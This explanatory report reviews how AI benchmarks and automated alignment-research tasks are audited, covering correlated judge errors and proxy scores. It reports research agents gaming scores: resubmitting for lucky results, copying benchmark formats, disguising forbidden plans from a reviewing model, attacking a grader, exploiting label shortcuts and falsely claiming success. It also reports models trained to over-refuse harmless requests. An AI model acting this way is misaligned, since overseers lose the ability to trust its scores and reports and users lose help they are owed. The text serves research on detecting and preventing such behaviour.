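It is hard to predict which models will share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more on their wrong answers. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection.

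Even a different type of judge may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language model as a judge. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The judges may all have read the written criterion in the same, fairly literal way, while the human label departed from it.

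### Specialist conventions and hard items

Shared errors are a particular problem in specialist fields, where the right answer may depend on a convention that models don't know. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An audit that had models re-answer such a benchmark would therefore flag many correct answer keys and miss any wrong key that matched the models' misconception.

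An auditor's verdict on an item is also weak evidence if the auditor can't solve the item. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that an earlier image classifier misclassified. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two model judges missed almost all the wrong labels a human annotator found in the dataset. A reviewer who saw only the judges' verdicts would have concluded that the labels were nearly perfect.

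### A judge weaker than the models it grades

On many benchmarks, a language model compares each answer with the key. If that model is too weak, it will reject correct answers even when the item is sound. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician first read every problem statement twice. The team edited 647 statements and marked 247 problems as unsuitable for the usual grading, for instance because they asked for a proof.

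Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's creators had trained for grading, and GPT-5 mini then each graded five models on the remaining problems. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined disagreements, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

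The choice of judge mattered most on the hardest problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower under Omni-Judge than under GPT-5 mini, by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points on the hardest quarter. It ranked first under GPT-5 mini but not under Omni-Judge.

The disagreements also exposed 14 faults in the dataset. Three were problem statements whose ambiguity went unnoticed in both readings and became clear only when someone tried to solve the problems. The other 11 were wrong or incomplete reference answers, which the team had not set out to check.

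One of those 11 problems asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a more complete answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, though for the wrong reasons, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference answer as correct. A more capable judge can't expose a wrong reference answer under that instruction.

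Graders can also discard evidence of a defect. One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but includes no figure. On 28 problems like this, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the necessary information, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that it was right. Of the two models used as graders, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. An auditor could find such problems by searching the answers for statements that information is missing.

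### Sound items that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark can fail to measure what it is supposed to measure even if every item has a clear question and a correct answer key. Psychologists call this a lack of construct validity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that competition for high scores makes the problem worse, because developers optimize their models for the benchmark instead of the ability it was designed to assess.

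In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) compared agents' scores on test cases they could use while working with their scores on hidden cases. The benchmark contains 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and the official score comes from the hidden cases. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could compare the two, solutions scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases supplied to agents. Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked fifth of 14 models on those cases instead of eighth.

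In one task, agents had to detect faults in machine bearings, and the hidden data came from machines the agents had not seen. Every solution scored perfectly on the supplied data, but the hidden scores were at least 67 points lower on average. A benchmark that graded agents on the supplied data would have measured how well a solution fits known machines, and an auditor checking each case for mistakes would have found none. To detect the problem, the auditor has to ask what the score is supposed to predict and then test that separately.

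### What real runs revealed

Cole and colleagues checked their tasks more thoroughly than usual before running the evaluation. They ran the grader separately from the agent. Build-time tests confirmed that an invalid submission received the lowest score and that an unchanged starting solution received the expected baseline score. The team had other agents try to score highly without doing the work, sometimes with access to the grader's source code. They also rejected tasks that a leading agent already did well on. A language model helped review each task against a rubric, and three people had to approve the task. The team kept 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed the automated checks.

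After the evaluation, language models read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every exploit attempt that the team counted. Thirty-eight runs (1.3%) contained such attempts, and eight of those runs earned some reward. Six of the eight came from a task that asks for a program to turn unfamiliar drawings into 3D models. The agents' programs instead returned stored copies of published example parts, or pieces of them. The designers had set the task's zero point at the score of such a copy, so after scaling, three of the six runs earned nothing and the other three earned 3 to 21 points. The remaining two of the eight runs had stored data outside the permitted workspace.

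The team set all eight scores to zero, which changed no model's rank. So the early checks had kept the damage small, but the team could find and remove the remaining undeserved scores only by reading the runs. The 38 attempts are a minimum, because people verified the attempts that models reported but do not appear to have read a random sample of the other runs. Cole and colleagues warn that finding no attempts by a model doesn't prove that it made none.

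*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 tasks in which agents repair faults in running software services. Before release, some agents tried to cheat and others looked for unfair flaws. The team also confirmed that the reference repair passed every task and that doing nothing failed. An agent exposed one serious flaw in an earlier version when it attacked the grader and ran its own code there instead of doing the task. The team attributes this to a badly built environment that lacked required submission criteria.

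Run records can also show that a grader is not rejecting correct work, even when it appears to be from the scores alone. In 1,638 of the main study's 3,000 runs, the agent performed every action in the reference repair, yet 672 of those runs failed. In 340 of the failed runs, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Another 329 failed a safety check, often because the agent made a harmful change after the repair.

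The researchers also tested the grader with a deliberately impossible task, in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second. The agent wrongly reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and the grader marked all 11 as failures.

Reading runs for cheating is itself a kind of audit, and its results depend heavily on the reader. Four models judged the same 2,272 Incident-Arena runs:

| Judge | Runs flagged as suspicious or worse |
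|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% |

Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.12 to 0.67. The judges agreed more on how to rank runs by suspiciousness, so much of the disagreement comes from where each judge sets its threshold. Without reliable human verdicts on a sample of runs, nobody can tell which threshold is right. The comparison also leaves out 728 runs, nearly all because at least one model refused to judge them. If runs that look like cyberattacks are more likely to trigger a refusal, some of the most important runs may be missing.

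### Does an auditor favor its own kind of work?

There is evidence that models acting as judges prefer their own answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt warn in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that this can distort comparisons between models, and it is one reason Cole and colleagues did not use a model judge for scoring. But this preference does not show that a model will overlook defects in tasks that it wrote or that suit it.

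Dong's experiment comes closer to this question, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the Python programs. Over eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra judged 30.0% of the defective programs bad enough to block, while a stronger model from Claude's developer, Anthropic, blocked only 3.6%. The Anthropic model noticed more problems but rarely rated them as serious. When every finding is counted, however minor, it flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 34.5%, which makes the gap in blocking look less like favoritism.

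It may have been lenient toward a related model's work, or it may reserve high severity ratings for worse faults. It also blocked fewer correct programs (3.3% compared with 16.0%) and ran with different sampling settings. Dong concludes that the result does not measure auditing ability. Separating favoritism from general leniency would require each auditor to judge programs from both companies. An auditor that showed favoritism would be more lenient toward its own company's programs than any difference in quality could explain.

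Using a model to select tasks can also skew a benchmark, even if the model has no bias. If developers keep only the tasks that a certain model fails, the benchmark will tend to understate that model's ability relative to other models. Cole and colleagues tried to limit this effect by using four models from two companies to judge difficulty.

Claims about an auditor's motives are more speculative. A company that audits a benchmark on which its own models compete has a commercial reason to remove the tasks they fail, but that isn't evidence that it does. A model might also approve exploitable training tasks because a later model would benefit from them. Studies of self-preference in judging answers don't test that possibility, and neither does Dong's comparison. A direct test would plant the same exploits in matched tasks, tell the auditor in some trials that its successor will train on them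 and in others that an unrelated model will, and compare how many exploits it reports in each case.

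## How are alignment tasks with a measurable score checked?

Alignment researchers try to make AI models behave as people intend. When an alignment problem has a measurable score, developers can give the problem to an agent as a task. The agent invents a training method and applies it to a model, and a grader measures how the trained model behaves. If the task is flawed, the agent can raise the score with a method that leaves the bad behaviour in place.

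Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built tasks of this kind for ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Turning it into a task took five decisions:

| Part of the task | Choice for sycophancy |
|---|---|
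| Behaviour to change | The model gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Proxy measure | Scores on parts of two public benchmarks, SycophancyEval and ELEPHANT |
| Budget | About 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor per method, and up to 48 hours for the whole search |
| Rules | No benchmark data in training, and no training answers from the agent itself or any larger model |
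| Grader | A separate program that loads the trained model, runs the benchmarks and returns the scores |

A proxy measure is a score that stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Here the goal is a model that stays truthful with real users, and the benchmarks only sample situations in which it might not. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel and shared their results on a leaderboard. For each benchmark, the grader calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

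share of the gap closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (1 − untrained model's score).

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score.

### Twenty-five examples, read by hand

The quality of the task depends first on the benchmarks, and Auto Benchmark Audit reported major issues more often in safety and alignment than in any other domain. Chen and colleagues checked their candidates by hand. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark and admitted it only if it met four conditions:

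- The recorded answers were right in the examples they read.
- The benchmark differed from the others for the same failure in its subject, source, grader or format.
- The responses showed the intended behaviour, and not a model that had misunderstood the test.
- The evaluation finished within about 30 minutes. If the full benchmark took too long, they used a representative part of it.

A language model had only a small role in admission. Some benchmarks come with a specially trained grading model. Where that model was too slow, the researchers substituted a stronger general model after checking that it reproduced the original grades. They paired a benchmark with a model only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 and the benchmark had at least 25 independently graded examples.

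Reading 25 examples will expose a benchmark that is mostly broken, but it can easily miss a moderate error rate. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the chance that a sample of 25 includes none of them is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The benchmarks averaged around 200 test examples, so a model auditor could have read every example for about $120 per benchmark, at $0.60 per task.

Wrong answers in the answer key can also let a method gain points by teaching the model to contradict users who are right. For example, if a user correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia but the answer key lists Sydney, the grader would count agreement as sycophancy. The researchers also read the responses before any agent had trained a model to raise the score, so they could not see how the grader would treat a model that had learned to score well.

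### Why gains on one benchmark are not enough

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another, the ordinary average is 45.5%, but the geometric mean is √(0.90 × 0.01), or about 9.5%. A method that closes 30% on both scores 30% under either average, so the geometric mean ranks it well ahead of the first method. If a method makes no progress on even one benchmark, or makes the model worse there, its whole score is zero.

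Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this protection by having a team of agents work on prompt injection (a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in the data it processes) with a score from only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two in the suite. The ordinary average of the three is about 20%, while the geometric mean gives zero. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply). All three winning methods improved on their own benchmark, but each one's average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

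The rule can hide honest partial progress. A method that helps a lot on two benchmarks and slightly hurts a third gets the same zero as one that does nothing. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, so weak ideas may explain some of those zeros. Still, when nearly every honest attempt at a task scores zero, the scores provide little evidence about which attempts were better.

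The team had to change the formula for the larger experiments, which scored ten kinds of behaviour. The untrained model already behaved well on most of the ten, and a single unchanged behaviour would have reduced the whole score to zero. The new score is the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten that did. A method that closes 40% of the gap on five behaviours and does nothing for the others scores 0.5 × 40%, or 20%. This formula treats behaviours that got worse the same as those that didn't change, so the team added a separate rule that rejects any method with a significant decline.

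### Refusing everything, and other cheap improvements

A trick that works on every benchmark still raises the geometric mean. For example, a model that refuses all requests will do well on any test that counts harmful answers. For the team that worked only on the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, methods that failed a check that models don't refuse harmless requests had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the most extreme case in these experiments, a trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

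In the larger experiments, the designers listed other ways a model could look safer without being safer, and blocked each before the agents started. A model that produces gibberish is harmless, so they measured coherence. A model might behave well only when it recognizes a test, so they measured how often it showed signs of recognizing one. They also checked whether the model refused too many harmless requests, and this check turned out to matter most. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but made the model refuse too many such requests, so without the check the task would have rewarded a less helpful model. The best method to pass every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed the one on refusals.

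The checks on general ability were looser. The main study used 300 knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 prompts and a pass rate of 75%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a drop has to exceed about 12 points to count, which an auditor could have calculated before the first run. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods the study reports, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would probably detect smaller losses, since both answer the same prompts.

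### A benchmark the agents never saw

Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which the agents' instructions did not name. It had to test the same behaviour with different material. For deception, the visible benchmarks tested whether a model lies under pressure, so a hidden test of whether it lies when told to would not have qualified. For sycophancy, the hidden benchmark involved a user who keeps pushing the model over several turns. The hidden data files were stored under a separate user account, and the agents' processes did not have permission to read them.

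The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. This is good evidence against narrow overfitting, but some hidden benchmarks were closer to the visible ones than others. For power seeking, the visible and hidden benchmarks used different games from the same collection of text adventures, MACHIAVELLI. If MACHIAVELLI's labels have a systematic fault, a method could exploit it on both benchmarks.

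The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, so they needed another test that had played no part in any choice. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which a model invents conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst moment from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. For two failures, they also ran it on methods from different places on the leaderboard:

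| Method | Petri rating for deception | Petri rating for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the method near the bottom had a positive score but produced a model that behaved worse than the untrained one. The method in the middle did about as well as the winner. The proxy therefore separated bad methods from decent ones but was little help in choosing among the decent ones. This pattern is tentative because the comparison covered only four methods for each of two failures, but the comparison takes little effort and any designer of such a task could repeat it. In the larger experiments, the agents worked directly on improving the Petri ratings, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

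### What the agents did to raise their scores

Models also checked the agents' work. Before training, Claude Opus 4.8 read the code of each proposed method for rule violations, and a second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description of it. After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 rated each part of every run record for suspicious behaviour, and Opus 4.8 reread the flagged records in full. This process confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Such rates depend heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 30.5% on open-ended research and 2.9% on narrower tasks.

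The agent cheated in three ways across the 39 runs, and some runs combined them. In 26 runs, it resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. Only one of the 39 runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, when a repeat of a method that already worked got a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

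An audit of the task could have prevented most of the resubmissions. The auditor submits the same model several times and sees whether the score changes. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten submissions will average about 3 points above the model's true score. The designer can then average several scores for each method, or rescore the finalists from scratch.

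Agents can only partly be prevented from copying a benchmark's format. These agents knew the names of the visible benchmarks and could search the web, so an auditor could have predicted that they would learn what the questions look like. A hidden benchmark in another format reduces what they gain from this. But someone still has to read the data each method builds to tell whether it is general practice material or an imitation of the test. For example, one agent planned to copy IFEval's types of constraint and describe them as generic.

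Detecting disguised plans depends most on watching the run. An auditor can test the reviewing model in advance by hiding forbidden steps in otherwise honest code and counting how many it catches, but a particular agent's intent to mislead the reviewer is visible only in its reasoning, if at all. The 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not strongly trying to avoid detection.

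Where possible, a technical barrier is better than a written rule. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents that were scored on the models they trained used test data for training and substituted other trained models for their own. They also broke explicit restrictions once these were no longer in their context window.

### Five shortcuts that nobody predicted

An earlier task shows how much careful designers can miss. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

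PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

The score is 0 for a student no better than its teacher and 1 for a student that does as well as one trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset where the model picks the better of two chat replies, and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

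The researchers had worked hard to make the task resistant to cheating. They removed all the labels from the agents' workspace and made sure that memorized text would not solve the problems. In a coding version, where the model judges whether programs are correct, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty. They also took the programs from several models, so that one model's style would not bias the results. The agents still found these shortcuts across the different versions of the task:

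| Shortcut | Why it worked | How an auditor could test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem | The most common answer was often correct | Measure how well an answer's frequency alone predicts its label |
| Work out which model wrote each program | Some models' programs were right more often | Measure how well authorship alone predicts the label |
| Write tests and run the programs | The results reveal the labels without the teacher or the student | Try to get the labels without using either model |
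| Change one prediction and resubmit | The score goes up if the new label is right | Submit two sets of predictions that differ in one place |
| Try many random seeds and keep the best | Unlimited scoring let agents tune their methods on the test set | Submit one method with several seeds and compare the scores |

The second shortcut existed partly because programs from several models were mixed as a precaution, which made authorship informative. The fourth requires only arithmetic. With 1,000 test examples, changing one prediction raises or lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and the direction reveals the label. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

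Wen and colleagues report that none of them predicted any of these hacks, though the tests in the last column are easy to list in hindsight. They tried to patch the task, but the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. So the researchers did the main search on the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit, and reserved mathematics and coding for testing whether the resulting methods transferred. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, adds that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

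The 0.97 probably somewhat overstates the method's performance, because agents could check their work against the test set as often as they liked. Transfer to new data is better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, they found no significant improvement.

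Testing on data of a different difficulty or from a different source did not expose the shortcuts. In mathematics and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on harder test questions, presumably because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. Chen and colleagues' later task prevented one form of cheating by having agents submit a trained model instead of predictions, so that they never saw the test questions. Agents could still benefit from luck, and resubmission became the most common form of cheating.

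### Finding one command among hundreds

Shortcuts that an audit doesn't anticipate have to be found in the run records. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this with HackBench, a set of 169 records from agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. One of the tasks is based on Wen and colleagues' problem. The median record has 264 commands and over a million characters, and the median number of commands that belong to the hack is one.

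Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so only 41 of the records contain natural hacks. For the other 128, a model inserted cheating commands into an honest record and changed the later output to match. Two other models checked each result, and people settled their disagreements.

A monitor has to return the numbers of the commands that make up the hack. Its score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

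F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the hack is one command and the monitor returns that command and a harmless one, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. On HackBench, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, averaged an F1 of 64.88%, and six of the eight scored below 53%. Every record in HackBench contains a hack, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would flag a run without one. Finding the exact command is also harder than noticing that a run is suspicious, and noticing is often enough to send the run to a person.

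When the agents ran the 13 tasks, some had placeholder graders. The weak-to-strong version gave every submission a score of 0.0, and four others gave a reward based on which files had changed. The records from these tasks can show attempts to inflate a research result, but not whether those attempts would have succeeded against a real grader. Running the reference solution would reveal such a placeholder immediately.

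### Knowing what honest progress looks like

Li and colleagues divide hacks into general and task-specific ones. A general hack, such as editing the grader or inventing a results file, would be cheating on almost any task, and an auditor can look for it with a standard checklist. A task-specific hack may consist of steps that would be normal in other tasks.

In one HackBench task, an agent has to teach an image classifier new classes without making it forget the old ones. The agent can freeze a model that already recognizes images well and add a simple rule that assigns each picture to the most similar class. Freezing a model is ordinary practice, but here it prevents forgetting because the model learns nothing new, and the score roughly equals that of a published method. In another task, a simulated one-legged robot is supposed to learn to hop, but it can collect about 1,000 points per attempt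 by standing still because the reward includes a bonus for not falling over. In a third, a model has to predict the next frames of a video of moving digits. Most of each frame is black, so a nearly black prediction can score better than one that shows the digits slightly out of place.

These commands don't look like tampering. To recognize the exploit, an auditor has to know what a real solution would do (learn the new classes, move the robot forward or draw the digits) and roughly what it would score. Li and colleagues found the exploits on their list by examining the graders, which is possible before any agent starts work.

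An auditor can check an alignment task by scoring some deliberately bad models on it. For sycophancy, one of them should contradict every user. If the user is wrong in every test question, that model gets a perfect score, and the benchmark needs questions in which the user is right. In Chen and colleagues' study, two training methods for deception, the best human idea and the best agent's method, guard against a similar mistake by including examples in which the model should go along with a true statement. The auditor can also score the untrained model, one that never commits to an answer, and one that refuses everything. If any of these beats a method that researchers already know to work, the score is measuring something other than the intended behavior.

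Checking whether a high score is legitimate requires at least one honest method to compare against and a sense of how well honest methods usually score. For sycophancy, published methods provide both. On a newer problem the auditor may have neither, and a sudden jump in the score could be a discovery or an exploit. When Wen and colleagues' score jumped from 0.23 to 0.97, a successful hack would have looked the same on the leaderboard, and the researchers needed the code and the transfer tests to tell the difference.

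Models can do some of this reviewing. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had the model Muse Spark 1.1 write sets of ten research tasks, such as repairing faulty training code, and revise them over ten rounds. Each reference solution had to score at least 0.9 before the round could continue. Separate sessions of the same model then judged whether the tasks measured the intended skill, were correct, could be solved and were useful. One of these sessions found that notes in the supporting files gave away the answers. From the scores alone, those tasks would have looked merely easy. The tasks from another round had the lowest scores so far and would have become the basis for the next version, but a reviewing session rejected them as not fairly solvable.

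These reviewers could read trial attempts as well as the files. But Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and reviewed the result, so a mistaken idea of what counts as honest progress could have gone uncaught at every stage.

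## What can an audit check when nobody knows the right answer?

Researchers could score the tasks in the previous section because they already knew how to recognize the behavior they wanted. They don't know how to do this for many open alignment problems, such as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Suppose a model reviews a program and detects a security flaw that the human reviewers missed. If training rewards the answers that reviewers believe, the model gets a higher reward for calling the program safe.

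A task built from this problem has no answer key, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. It has no reference solution, because researchers don't know of a method that works. They also don't agree on a measure, so a higher score may not mean progress. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge, has the same gaps.

### Which checks still work

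| Check | Use without an answer key |
|---|---|
| Compare models' answers with the key | None. Models may agree with each other and all be wrong |
| Look for items that strong models fail | None. Nobody can mark the answers |
| Run the reference solution | None |
| Compare the instruction, environment and grader | Still finds contradictions among these three parts |
| Look for missing files, software or permissions | Works as before |
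| Look for leaked information | Still finds hints about what the grader rewards |
| Check that the output can be graded | Shows whether the required format is clear and whether repeated grading gives the same score |
| Submit empty or deliberately bad work | Works as before |
| Search for exploits | Finds only those that plainly skip the work |
| Check that a repaired grader still passes honest work | None, unless someone has an honest solution |
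| Review a random sample of tasks that passed the audit | Finds only defects that the reviewers can recognize |

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether parts of the task conflict, or whether a submission that obviously makes no progress scores well. If a model that gives the same reply to every question gets a high score, the grader is faulty, whatever the right answers are. But if an elaborate new training method gets a high score, the auditor can't compare it with the usual score of an honest method. Consistent grading doesn't show that the scores are right either, since two graders can agree because they share a mistake. An audit can therefore show that such a task is bad, but passing the audit is only weak evidence that the task is good.

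### Errors that reviewers approve

A larger worry is that people will accept wrong results because they look right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that a new model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

Their argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable one, unlike deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, which is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Alignment research depends on many hard-to-supervise judgments because researchers can't directly measure how a very capable model would behave when it could do serious harm.

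Training on human feedback makes errors harder to find because it discourages the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they approve. Agents may also make mistakes no person would make, write more than people can read carefully, or rely on arguments people can't follow.

Individually correct studies can together support a wrong conclusion. This research would end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least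 10%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why alignment may lack this protection. Researchers have to make a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. They can safely test a new drug in a laboratory dish, but the result may not predict what happens in patients, and the more informative test of giving it to patients may kill them. The direct test of an extremely capable model would be to release it and see what it does, which could be catastrophic. A developer that wants a more profitable model can safely get much more direct feedback.

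How serious this is depends partly on whether findings from current models carry over to more capable ones. If each model differs only slightly from the last, researchers may be able to correct their methods along the way. Reviewers could also trust AI-written studies less, knowing that some contain hidden errors. This would make reviewers less likely to become overconfident, but they would learn less from each study.

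The evidence for the argument has to be indirect, because nobody can count the errors that everyone missed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models make misleading claims under pressure, but only in cases that the testers caught.

### An auditor with the same blind spots

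The argument also applies to a model that audits research tasks. Suppose 30 of 100 draft tasks rest on a mistaken assumption, and the auditor never flags a sound task. If it flags 80% of the mistaken ones, it passes 76 tasks, of which 6 (8%) are mistaken. If it flags only 20%, it passes 94, of which 24 are mistaken, so passing the audit lowers the chance that a task is mistaken only from 30% to 26%.

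An auditor can fall into the weaker case even if it does well on general tests. A model that writes a task usually corrects the mistakes it recognizes before submitting the draft, so the remaining mistakes are mainly ones it tends to miss. A copy of that model used as the auditor is likely to miss them too. If the auditor also reads the writer's explanation of why the measure is valid, it may accept the assumption it should be questioning.

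An auditor's blind spots matter more when it reports no flaw than when it reports one. Anyone can confirm that a file is missing or that two instructions conflict, whichever model found the problem. But if the auditor reports that a measure of honesty seems valid, a reader needs to know whether it would have noticed a false assumption. Using a different model as the auditor helps only if that model has different blind spots.

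### Fixing the measure in advance

Chen and colleagues reply that some alignment work avoids part of this problem. They used benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than a reviewer's opinion of the research, to determine whether their agents' methods had worked, so an agent couldn't raise its score just by writing a persuasive paper.

However, somebody still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are only proxies for misbehavior in real use and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to improve. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which makes each test slow.

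One experiment shows both the appeal and the limit of a fixed measure. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's score on an automated behavioral audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, and the audit covered only ten known failures, so the result doesn't show that the early version had become nearly as safe as the released model in other respects.

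The score in the weak-to-strong task depended on correct labels that the researchers hid from the agents. When people supervise a model more capable than themselves, nobody has those labels. Anthropic says the team chose the problem because it had a single objective measure, and that "most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat". It hopes better weak-to-strong methods could later train agents to evaluate less measurable work, but that depends on whether the methods transfer.

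For now, people can follow what the agents propose. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand.

### A model that writes and judges benchmarks

In AutoBenchmark, the task-writing experiment from the previous section, Li and colleagues had Muse Spark 1.1 decide what a benchmark should measure as well as how to measure it. The agent revised its tasks each round to make them harder, but low scores alone could have rewarded it for making them impossible. Five separate sessions of the same model therefore judged each version on these questions:

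- **Construct validity:** Do the tasks measure the intended research skill or something incidental?
- **Correctness:** Are the materials, reference answers and scoring right, and free of leaks?
- **Feasibility:** Could a more capable agent solve the tasks with what it receives?
- **Usefulness:** Would progress on the tasks help with real scientific work?
- **Overall:** Is the whole design credible and free of serious problems?

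A version had to pass all five before the agent could build on it. The judges could not see one another's verdicts or search the web. They had to cite evidence from the files, and any claim they couldn't verify in the files counted against the benchmark. From the second round, another judge examined each change that would be visible to the models attempting the tasks, and checked whether an independent author would have made it without knowing how those models had answered. This discouraged the agent from making a task harder just by exploiting one model's mistakes.

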